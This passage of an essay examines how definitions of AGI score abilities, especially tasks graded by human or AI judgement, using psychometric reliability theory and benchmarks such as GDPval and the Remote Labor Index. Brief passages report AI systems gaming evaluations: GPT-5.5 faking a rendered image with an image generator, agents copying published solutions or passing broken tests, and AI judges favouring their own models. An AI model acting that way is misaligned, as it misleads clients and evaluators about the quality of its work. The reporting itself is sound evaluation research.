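*A Definition of AGI* is the most detailed attempt to turn a broad definition into a number. Dan Hendrycks and 32 coauthors require an AI to match a well-educated adult across ten broad abilities. They take the list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

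| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed scores for only these two models, so the scores don't show how the latest models would do.

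Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI doesn't require agreed scoring. They describe it as a collection of well-scoped tasks that anyone can assess by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Graders may arrive at different totals, and readers can decide whether a grader's judgement seems reasonable. The researchers name existing datasets for many abilities, but usually treat a good result on a dataset as necessary rather than sufficient. A system that has memorised the questions doesn't get the points. This sensibly guards against mistaking a test score for the ability itself, as Boring's readers did.

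Writing is worth three points, and a system can earn all three by scoring at least 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. So the measure includes a task that graders have to judge, but sets a modest standard for it. GPT-4 already had full marks for writing in 2023, so later models can't score higher even if they write much better.

Six points go to fluency, one for each of six kinds, including the generation of ideas. A grader might ask for as many uses of a pencil as possible in 60 seconds, or for ways to get a reluctant child to go to school. The system earns each point if it does at least as well as a typical well-educated adult on measures such as the number and originality of its responses. These are much easier to grade than whether the ideas are any good. But a parent with a reluctant child needs one suggestion that works, and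 a laboratory choosing research projects has a similar need.

Other abilities that people use in tasks scored by judgement are tested through questions with checkable answers. Planning is worth one point. In a typical problem, the system has to arrange 14 days in London, Bucharest and Reykjavik, with a given number of days in each city, a friend to meet in Bucharest and only certain direct flights. Anyone can check whether an itinerary meets the conditions, because the person who wrote the problem has already decided what the traveller wants. For theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, a question describes a closed can of crisps with mould inside and asks whether a shopper who picks it up is likely to know. For moral common sense, the system has to say whether people would be angry at someone who burned children for fun. Almost everyone agrees on the answer, so getting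 it right is little evidence of how the system would handle a hard moral question.

In a rough comparison, GPT-5 did better on the abilities that are harder to grade. Scores for writing, fluency, voice quality, and image and video generation depend most obviously on a grader's impression. Together these abilities are worth 15 points, and GPT-5 earned 11 of them, or 73 percent. It earned 46 of the other 85 points, or 54 percent. Its worst result was a zero for long-term memory storage, which is tested with tasks that are trivial to check, such as repeating a phone number two days after hearing it.

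This comparison is some evidence against the idea that a measure made of checkable tasks must overstate AI's ability. But it is crude, because the fluency points include checkable tasks such as naming objects, and some tasks in the other group also need judgement. GPT-5 may have done well on the judged tasks mostly because they were easy. They didn't include writing an outstanding essay or choosing between research projects.

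Hendrycks and colleagues would not expect an AGI to do everything that specialists can. They leave out physical skills and specialised economic know-how, and they call a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without humans "Recursive AI". A system could therefore be an AGI in their sense and still be hopeless at choosing research projects, because most well-educated adults are hopeless at it too. This would be true even if everyone agreed on how to score the choice.

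Todd guesses that even a score of 100 percent wouldn't be enough for AGI, because the list will miss abilities that are hard to build a benchmark for. The tests for planning and for ideas suggest that a perfect score can also miss part of an ability that is on the list, because the test covers only what is easiest to grade.

### Leaving out creativity

Burnell and colleagues' framework for Google DeepMind also divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine these.

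In this framework, evaluators would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would report what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, while a serious weakness in any one would probably leave it unable to do some things that most people can. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical systems and publish no scores for real ones. They say that good tests are still missing for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

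Comparing a system with a sample of people allows its score to be stated as the percentage of people it outperforms, but someone still has to grade the responses. Social cognition, for example, includes responding appropriately in social situations. Evaluators would have to compare a system's response to a mourner with people's responses before reporting that it comforts the mourner better than 60 percent of people do.

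Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of their ten faculties for two reasons. A creative product is usually expected to be both novel and of high quality, but quality is highly subjective and differs from field to field, especially when something is entirely new. Novelty and quality are also arguably features of intelligent behaviour in general, which would make a separate faculty unnecessary.

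They reply that evaluators can still test the mental processes involved in creativity. The framework already covers knowledge of the world, problem solving, and cognitive flexibility, which includes the ability to produce a wide variety of ideas. If a system knows little about chemistry and can't think of more than one approach to a problem, we can predict that it won't be a creative chemist without asking anyone to rate its creations.

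Testing the components works better for detecting failure than for confirming success. A research director may know the field thoroughly, solve set problems and come up with thirty possible projects, and still choose a dull one. Burnell and colleagues accept the general point elsewhere in the paper. They include the two composite faculties because evaluators need to see how well a system combines its abilities, and they warn that cognitive tests can't replace tests of the whole job a user wants the system to do. By the same reasoning, testing whole creative products would add something to tests of the components.

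Burnell and colleagues' other reason, that novelty and quality are features of all intelligent behaviour, doesn't help much here either. If they are, they should show up in tests of the other faculties, but only if those tests give credit for an answer that is better than expected, which a test with one correct answer can't do. Still, Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point, and they discuss creativity as one of several further things that evaluators will need to consider. They don't claim that a system without creativity would be AGI.

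### Tests that rely on judges

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that benchmarks typically measure competence in "closed worlds", where the task is well specified, while claims about AGI often imply that a system can operate in an open one. Some proposed tests address this by letting a person decide what to ask.

The best-known test is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which judges chat by text and try to tell the computer from the human. The judges may ask about anything, including poetry and grief. Legg and Hutter object that the result depends on who the judges are. Judges have mistaken clearly unintelligent programs for people, and at least one human failed because the judge thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare. Part of the problem is that the judges are looking for humanness. Ng (2026) recalls in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that simulated typing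 errors helped programs fool judges in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's test.

Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the judge decides whether a computer can work as well as a skilled human, rather than whether it can pass for a human as in the original Turing test. The judge designs several days of work that someone can do on a computer with internet access, and doesn't reveal it beforehand. For example, the test subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way.

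Ng argues that developers end up tuning their models to fixed tests, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set of tasks covers only a small part of intelligence. Ng also thinks some companies claim to be close to AGI by setting a low bar, which misleads students choosing what to study and executives choosing investments. A surprise job is harder to prepare for, and it could include as many tasks scored by judgment as the judge wants, apart from physical ones.

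But Ng gives no rule for deciding whether the computer did as well as the human. In the call centre, one manager might count resolved complaints, while another might listen for patience with angry callers. The result also depends on which job the judge chooses. A judge who assigned three days of bug fixing would be testing checkable work, and one successful week in a call centre would be little evidence of ability in other work. To show generality, a system would have to pass with many judges who chose very different jobs.

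Legg has since proposed a test for "minimal AGI" that gives the judges a different role, as described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. A system first has to pass a broad set of such tasks. Teams of people then get full access to every detail of the system and search for weak points. If they find none after months of searching, the system qualifies.

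This requires less agreement than marking every answer. If a team finds an ordinary task at which the system fails badly, that settles the dispute, and people can recognise many bad failures even in judged tasks, such as the therapist's useless answer about the break-up. It is harder to agree about mediocre performance. If a system always gave passable but slightly dull advice, some members of the team would call that a weakness and others would say most people do no better.

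A clean result is also only as reliable as the search behind it. Legg and Hutter made the same point about testing sequences for randomness, since a sequence may pass all our tests and still contain a pattern that nobody has looked for. And a company would have to either give outsiders access to its system for months or choose the searchers itself, which would give it some influence over the result.

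Minimal AGI leaves out some of the hardest tasks that need judges to score them, because most people can't do those tasks. Legg reserves "full AGI" for systems that cover the entire range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies.

### Where each definition stands

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The Levels of AGI, *A Definition of AGI* and Chollet's approach did not, and the result under economic definitions was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones selected and scored the definitions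 alone, so another researcher might score some of them differently.

The same caution applies to the table below. "Restricted in principle" means the definition covers only tasks with a fixed score, whatever its creators think of judged tasks. "Restricted in practice" means the definition is broader, but the proposed tests leave out important judged tasks. "Open" means judged tasks can count, and people may have to decide how well a system did.

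| Definition or test | What it counts | Who or what scores it | What it leaves out | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Expected reward across all computable environments | The reward built into each environment | Tasks without a built-in reward | Restricted in principle |
| Relative AGI (Majumdar) | Performance on a stated set of tasks | A scoring function attached to each task | Tasks without a scoring function | Restricted in principle |
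| Numerical gates (*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*) | Results above set thresholds | The chosen tests | Depends on the tests | Depends on how people score the tests |
| Learning efficiency (ARC Prize) | How efficiently a system learns new skills | Exact match with the correct grid | Language and cultural knowledge | Restricted in practice |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Performance relative to a sample of adults | Cognitive tests, some of which don't exist yet | Creativity as a faculty of its own | Restricted in practice on creativity, otherwise open |
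| Score out of 100 (*A Definition of AGI*) | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Anyone, by hand or with existing tests | Physical skills and specialist know-how | Open, with easy tests for judged tasks |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Range and quality of performance on tasks people value | Future benchmarks | Physical tasks, which are optional | Open |
| OpenAI's definition | Most economically valuable work | In effect, employers and customers | Unpaid tasks | Open |
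| Turing's imitation game | Passing for a human in conversation | Human judges | Whatever doesn't show in a text chat | Open |
| Turing-AGI Test (Ng) | Several days of unannounced work | Comparison with a skilled human, by no stated rule | Physical work | Open |
| Minimal AGI (Legg, as reported by The Decoder) | Cognitive tasks that most people can do | A set of tests, then teams searching for weaknesses | Exceptional achievements | Open |

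## The argument from reliability, and whether judgement can be scored well enough

Most of the definitions in the table allow judged tasks to count, so someone has to score them, and the people who care most about the scores want different results. A company may profit from announcing AGI, while a critic who has said for years that AGI is far away would rather not retract it. The best case for leaving judged tasks out is that their scores are too unsteady to settle a dispute between those two:

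1. A measure must give the same result whoever applies it.
2. Judged tasks don't give the same result whoever scores them.
3. If the result depends on the scorer, people with a stake in it can move the goalposts by choosing scorers or standards that suit them.
4. So a measure of general ability should not count judged tasks.

The Norwegian grant reviewers are good evidence for the second premise, and Ng's complaint that companies set a low bar for AGI and then claim to be near it illustrates the third. But the first two premises are too strong as stated, and the third also applies to checkable tasks.

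### How much agreement a measure needs

Taken literally, the first premise rules out nearly every psychological test. Even the Rosenberg self-esteem scale, whose scores correlate at .95 between two sittings a week apart, doesn't give the same person quite the same result twice. Testers accept this and ask for as much reliability as the use of the score requires. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes such minimums for evaluations of AI agents, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters corrected for chance. The minimums are 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scores of safety and bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system.

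A more reasonable first premise is that a measure must be reliable enough for its purpose. Falling short has a cost, which we can calculate. Suppose a laboratory tests many AI systems to find out how closely programming ability goes with judgement about research plans. Each score is a true value plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other, they don't affect how far the two sets of scores move together, but they do add to the spread of each set. A correlation divides the shared movement by the spreads, so it shrinks:

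observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

If the true correlation between programming ability and research judgement is 0.8, the programming test has a reliability of 0.9 and the ratings of research plans have a reliability of 0.5, the laboratory will observe a correlation of 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.54. It may conclude that the two abilities are largely separate, when the observed correlation is low in large part because the ratings are unreliable.

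That is a real objection to careless use of judged scores, but the formula can also be reversed. Someone who knows both reliabilities can divide 0.54 by √0.45 to recover 0.8. The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the estimates of reliability, and with a handful of systems it will be rough. Still, the laboratory learned something true about the systems' research judgement from ratings that were half error, which it could not have done by refusing to collect them.

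### Averaging several judges

The second premise is about individual judges, and nobody has to rely on just one. When several people score the same work and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel in the average. The true differences between pieces of work stay the same size, while the error variance is divided by the number of judges. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula, where *r* is the reliability of one judge and *k* is the number of judges:

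reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If one judge has a reliability of 0.4, the average score of five such judges has a reliability of 5 × 0.4 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 2 ÷ 2.6 = 0.77. The table shows the results of this formula for that case and for the least and most reliable of the Norwegian funders.

| Reliability of one judge | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Judges needed for 0.75 |
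|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.18 (lowest funder) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 14 |
| 0.29 (highest funder) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 8 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 5 |

A research funder with thousands of applications can't pay fourteen reviewers for each, but an organisation that wants to know whether a particular system is an AGI could pay that many, because it has only a few systems to test.

The formula fails if the judges share a mistake. If they all overrate confident prose, its average score will be too high, and their close agreement will make the panel look excellent. The formula also can't settle a difference in standards, like the one between the two literary critics. A large panel of such critics would give a stable average, which satisfies the demand for reliability, but people could still argue about what the score means.

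### What psychologists did about human intelligence

The psychologists who first measured human intelligence had to decide what to do about abilities they couldn't test well. Boring's 1923 line, "Intelligence is what the tests test", was based on the observation that people who repeat an intelligence test get about the same score, and that a different test puts them in roughly the same order. The tests were evidently detecting something stable, and Boring named it after them. His line is therefore a weaker precedent for excluding such abilities than it looks.

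The name was to hold only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". Boring explained that this could be done by measuring another capacity in a large number of people and seeing how well it correlates with the intelligence test. Applied to AGI, this method would start with checkable tasks, then score judged tasks as well as possible to see how the two are related. Starting with measurement has some merit, since Linn (1989), in *Intelligence*, reports broad agreement among psychologists on the fundamentals of measuring ability, and much less on how to define intelligence.

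In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, Lippmann (1922) ridiculed the idea that a convenient test could be complete. He imagined a committee of sports experts devising tests of athletic ability that had to measure a man's capacity for his whole career, suit large groups, and take no more than an hour, which would rule out the marathon.

The social scientist Louis Guttman held that a question belongs in an intelligence test only if it asks about an objective rule (logical, factual or about word meaning) and that rule orders the answers from very right to very wrong. This is the closest psychology comes to a restricted measure, but it admits some tasks that a restricted measure would exclude, because competent people can disagree about how a factual rule applies. Two doctors may give different diagnoses to a patient who has exactly one disease. Diagnosis would qualify under Guttman's definition,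 although it is a judged task until someone establishes what the patient has. Many forecasts about research projects would qualify for the same reason. Choosing the better of two novels would qualify only if critics are right or wrong about novels in the way that doctors are about diseases.

### The dispute over emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence, the ability to reason about emotions, is a closer parallel because psychologists tried to test it without an agreed answer key. The best-known test is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT. In one kind of question, test-takers see a face and rate how strongly it expresses an emotion. At first, the test's developers scored answers by general consensus. If 40 percent of a large sample gave an answer, anyone who chose it earned 0.40 of a point. The developers reasoned that emotional expression had evolved, so most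 people should be able to read it.

Critics objected that this might fail to identify people who are unusually good at understanding emotions. Someone who notices a trace of contempt that most people miss will lose points for it. An AI with better judgement than its judges could lose marks in the same way.

The psychologists then recommended a key based on experts. If 81 percent of the experts picked an answer, it was worth 0.81. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0* (2003) compared the choices of 21 emotion researchers with those of 2,112 ordinary test-takers. The experts agreed with one another more than the public did, especially about faces, where research gives clearer answers. The two groups endorsed many of the same answers, and scores calculated from the two keys correlated at .96. This was good for reliability but did little to meet the objection, because an expert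 key that gives almost the same scores as the public's will miss mostly the same talent.

Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, looked at who chose each answer. On several questions, the answer that experts considered most correct was not the one most associated with high ability, and the questions were too easy to challenge high-ability people. Fiori and colleagues estimated ability from the same test, so their method can show that the scoring key is inconsistent but not which answers are right.

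In 2025 the test's developers published a revision, the MSCEIT 2, in which they changed the scoring method from voting to discussion (*Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, 2025).

Eight psychologists received manuals of 12 to 22 pages summarising the research on each part of the test, and used them to mark every possible answer as correct, partly correct or wrong. They then discussed the answers they disagreed on and removed any question that still had no clear answer.

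They discarded only 6 of 159 questions in this way, though it must have helped that the developers had written the questions with published research in mind. Later cuts, mostly for other reasons, reduced the test to 83 questions. The total score had a reliability of .88 among 3,000 Americans and Canadians. Three of the four parts of the test reached .70 to .75, but the fourth, on connecting emotions with bodily sensations and other experiences, reached only .56.

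The test was also less precise for high scorers. On a scale where the average is 100, the 95 percent margin of error was about 15 points either way for someone who scored 130 and about 9 for someone who scored 85. A single reliability figure does not show this difference, which would matter a great deal in a test meant for very capable AI systems.

Reliable scores didn't settle what the test measures. Psychologists investigate this with factor analysis, a search for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations between answers. The theory behind the original MSCEIT had four abilities, but some researchers found only three in the scores. The rating scales may have been part of the problem, because some people habitually use the high end and others the low end. For the revised test, the developers predicted that one overall dimension would fit the 3,000 people's answers. It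 fitted poorly, but four dimensions fitted well, and in the final version these correlated with each other at .52 to .91. Earlier studies had found that emotional intelligence correlates at around .60 with other broad mental abilities, after correction for unreliability.

So psychologists took an ability that seemed to have no answer key, built a fairly reliable test of it, and gathered evidence that it belongs with the other mental abilities. They removed the questions without clear answers instead of removing the whole subject. But the remaining questions are those experts can settle by discussion, and someone may answer them all correctly and still be bad at comforting a widow.

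### Professionals as judges of AI's work

AI researchers have recently begun to score work by human judgement on a large scale. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. A task might call for a legal memo, a sales forecast or an engineering design. For 220 of the tasks, another professional from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled responses. The main measure is how often a model's work was ranked above or equal to the human expert's.

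Two graders of the same work agreed 70.8 percent of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them declared a tie. That is only 20.8 points above the 50 percent expected if both picked winners by tossing a coin. If we ignore ties and assume that each side wins half the comparisons, 70.8 percent corresponds to a reliability of about 0.42 for a single grader. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of about 0.68 for the combined judgement of the three graders who looked at each piece of work.

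A model's overall score is much more precise than the score for one piece of work. Each model did every task three times, which gave nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in all. For a model that wins about half of them, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is between 1 and 3.5 percentage points, depending on how strongly the nine results for a task are correlated. So graders who often disagree about a single memo can still produce a fairly precise score for a model.

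Precise grading was slow. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model's attempts at a task took about as long as doing the task, which averaged nine and a half hours. Even without labels, the work also contained clues to who had done it. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Some of the disagreement was probably about standards. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as layout, and GPT-5 did best on accuracy. A grader who cares most about layout and a grader who checks the arithmetic could rank the two models differently without either making a mistake. Reporting appearance and accuracy separately would resolve much of this disagreement, but using a larger panel would not.

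Of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, equalling or beating the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the testing company Artificial Analysis's ranking on GDPval's tasks, with 1890 points. Those points compare models with one another, so they don't measure how often the model beats a professional.

### Would a client accept it?

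*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including architectural plans, animated advertisements and product designs. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They take the client's point of view so that their personal taste matters less.

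Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that evaluators can recognise acceptable work. The best system in the study succeeded on only 2.5 percent of projects, and evaluators who reject almost everything will almost always agree. Two evaluators who each accepted 3 percent of projects at random would agree 94 percent of the time. The evaluators' comparisons between two AI systems are better evidence. With three possible verdicts, they agreed 56.9 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance, and took opposite sides only 5.9 percent of the time.

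Success rates have since risen. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which covered the results in July, gave 16.1 percent for Fable 5. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

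Mazeika and colleagues also tried rubrics, lists of specific requirements that a grader checks one by one. A rubric replaces one large judgement with many small ones, which are usually easier to agree on. But in early trials, some work met the listed requirements and still fell short of professional standards, especially in design. They went back to an overall judgement with a written explanation. Training graders in a shared scheme does not guarantee agreement either, as Brimi found with the essay.

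Both benchmarks make judgement easier by specifying the work in advance. Graders considered 89 percent of GDPval's tasks well specified, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even high scores would not mean AI could do these jobs from start to finish. The agreement figures are limited in the same way. They show that professionals can judge a finished floor plan against a brief, but not how well they would agree about which building to commission.

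### AI judges

Since human judges are slow and expensive, many evaluators use AI models instead. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader from GPT-5, which agreed with human experts 65.7 percent of the time, about five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. The grader agreed with the experts less when grading capable OpenAI models, in line with other evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. The researchers still recommend using human experts.

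*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), an October study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, relies on an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for its main results. The judge sees the task, a rubric and two pieces of work without knowing which is the AI's. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, and any two of the three judges agreed 72.3 to 77.2 percent of the time. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend much on which model does the judging, but all three may share a bias that human experts would not. Caban likewise points out that judges can agree on a distorted signal.

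The Center for AI Safety found a large distortion of this kind. It built an AI judge that opens both pieces of work in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the judge until the overall success rate it gave four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' 3.3 percent, then applied it to two newer models.

| Model | Success rate, human evaluators | Success rate, AI judge |
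|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge put the systems in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but overstated the success of the new models by a factor of two to three. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client had asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and AI systems are still weak at using 3D software. Averaging the scores from a hundred copies of the judge would not help, because they would all miss the same thing.

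AI judges may therefore be good enough to tell which of two systems is better, but this judge failed at measuring whether a system reaches a fixed level, which definitions of AGI usually require. Evaluators can detect this problem by having humans grade a sample of the same work, provided they renew the sample for each generation of models. Many evaluators don't report enough for readers to tell whether their judges have the problem. Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate the main problems, so the proportion may differ across the field.

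### Automatic scorers make mistakes too

The argument for exclusion rests on comparing judges with an ideal automatic scorer. Real automatic scorers contain errors, and repeating the test doesn't expose them because the score comes out the same every time. Caban points out that when a single fixed rule does the scoring, there is no second rater, so the usual measures of reliability are undefined. Bercovich's two experts, who each write a separate program to check the results, would provide a second rater.

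OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark it had recommended before withdrawing its support, suggests how many errors a second check can find. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by researchers confirmed 200 of these, and a separate review with five software engineers per task confirmed 249. Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked too little and accepted incomplete repairs. The engineers found tests that checked too little in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents found them in 4.1 percent. In other tasks, the instructions left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

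The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Those passes are poor evidence of programming ability, since the model may have submitted incomplete repairs or guessed what the hidden tests required. Work that passes sound tests can also fall short, as METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed.

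Other benchmarks have similar faults. Caban cites a study in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of a set of airline booking tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 15 benchmarks and found agents earning credit without showing the ability being tested, for example by copying a published solution instead of solving the problem.

A faulty test is easier to fix than a faulty panel of judges, because an engineer can correct the test once and rerun every model. But human judges' errors are more likely to be random, and the effect of random errors shrinks as judges are added. Neither kind of scoring is reliable enough to justify excluding the other.

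### Who can move the goalposts

The third premise is right that judged scores leave room for manipulation. A company could convene ten panels and publish only the most favourable verdict, or change the standard after seeing the results. Even careful researchers change their scoring afterwards. When the video questions in the MSCEIT 2 proved too easy, its developers made them harder by withdrawing credit for partly correct answers. They had a good technical reason and disclosed the change, but a company whose product had just missed the standard could also find a technical reason to change the scoring.

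However, random disagreement between judges favours nobody. To exploit it, someone has to control which judges or results count. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing in advance the tasks, the pass mark, how judges are chosen and what they are asked, hiding who did the work, and publishing every verdict. GDPval is an encouraging example, because its graders ranked a competitor's model first even though OpenAI paid for the benchmark and tested its own models on it.

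Checkable tasks also leave room for manipulation, because someone has to choose them. A company can pick the benchmarks its system does well on, and a critic can reject each benchmark once a system passes it. OpenAI abandoned two coding benchmarks in 2026 after finding real faults in both, but outsiders had to judge whether those faults were serious enough to justify the decision. The parties to a bet or contract may still benefit from agreeing on a checkable rule in advance, because they need a verdict more than a complete account of the system's ability.

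To justify excluding judged tasks, one must show that the noise they add outweighs the information they provide, not just that they are noisy. Suppose that general ability consisted of two equal parts, checkable skill and judged skill, with a true correlation of 0.5 between them, and that we could measure the checkable part without error. A test of that part alone would correlate at 0.87 with general ability. If we added a score for the judged part from one judge with a reliability of 0.4, and gave both scores equal weight, the correlation would still be 0.87, because the extra information would only just make up for the extra noise. With the average of five such judges, it would rise to 0.96. Leaving out the judged tasks would therefore lose almost nothing if only one judge were available, but would produce a worse measure if five were.

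## Whether a restricted measure still measures general ability

The figure of 0.87 depends on the assumption that general ability consists of checkable skill and judged skill in equal parts, which many people would reject. They might say instead that general ability is a single thing inside a system that affects both kinds of task, so a long enough test of programming and mathematics would measure it well. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what makes a test measure one thing rather than another, and their answers have different consequences for testers who want to exclude judged tasks.

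### How psychologists decide what a test measures

A test-maker can defend a spelling test for ten-year-olds by showing that it fairly samples the words they should know. Nobody has a comparable list to sample from for anxiety or intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed a way to validate tests of such attributes, after a committee of the American Psychological Association had spent four years working out what psychologists should investigate before they publish a test.

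The psychologist first writes down how the construct should relate to other constructs and to things people can observe. Someone who reasons well, for example, should have a good working memory and be good at continuing number sequences. Cronbach and Meehl called this set of predictions a nomological network, or "lawful network" in Trochim's translation (*The Nomological Network*). The psychologist then gives people the new test along with tests of the other things in the network. If scores on the new test correlate with the scores they should and not with the others, that is evidence that the test measures the construct.

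A tester who follows this method may leave judged tasks out of the test but must keep them in the network. Most people expect someone with high general ability to be better than average at choosing research projects. A test made of programming problems could still be a good measure of general ability if its scores rose and fell with the quality of such choices, and the tester has to check whether they do. Deleting this prediction because it is hard to check would change the meaning of "general ability".

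Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, objected to the older habit of dividing validity into separate types, partly because it ignored what happens when people act on the scores. According to Messick (1995), a test can fail in two ways: it can leave out important parts of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or its scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the construct (construct-irrelevant variance).

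If judged tasks are part of general ability, a measure that drops them underrepresents it. Keeping them risks irrelevant variance, for example from a panel's shared taste for confident prose. But checkable tests have both faults too. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's results may not predict how well it handles larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks in their review require answers in a particular format, and a model can lose marks for formatting even when its reasoning is sound.

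Michael Kane, who refined Messick's approach, treats the interpretation of a score as a chain of inferences. A tester might go from a model's score on the test problems to its likely score on similar problems, then to an ability, and then to how well the model would do a job. Each step needs evidence, and larger steps need more. Kane's approach therefore allows a restricted test if the conclusion is equally restricted. Claiming that a model solves most programming problems of a certain kind takes little more than a fair sample of those problems, but claiming that it has general ability also takes evidence that the result extends to tasks the test left out.

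Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, shows why more checkable tasks can't provide evidence that a restricted score measures general ability. The argument borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called a thing "grue" if someone has examined it and found it green, or if nobody has examined it yet and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for the next one. In the same way, "has general ability" and "is good at checkable tasks" fit every score on a restricted test equally well. They differ only in what they imply about judged tasks, so ten thousand more programming problems would not favour either description. Anyone who wants to treat a restricted score as a measure of general ability has to look at some judged tasks eventually.

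The psychologist Denny Borsboom argues that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The test doesn't have to cover a representative range of tasks. If general ability exists and causes scores on programming problems, then programming problems measure it, and leaving out research planning doesn't make the test less valid. This account supports a restricted test more than the others do, but it requires the tester to show that the system has such an attribute.

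In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares the accounts as a basis for testing language models and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's. Borsboom's account demands too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving the way people do when they reason. Interpretability researchers have found mechanisms for narrow tasks and concepts, such as addition and the Golden Gate Bridge, but none yet for reasoning in general. Messick's and Kane's accounts avoid that problem, but they focus on what people infer from a score and do little to explain what the score measures. Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network gives the construct meaning through its relations to other things, without requiring anyone to believe that the construct exists inside the model.

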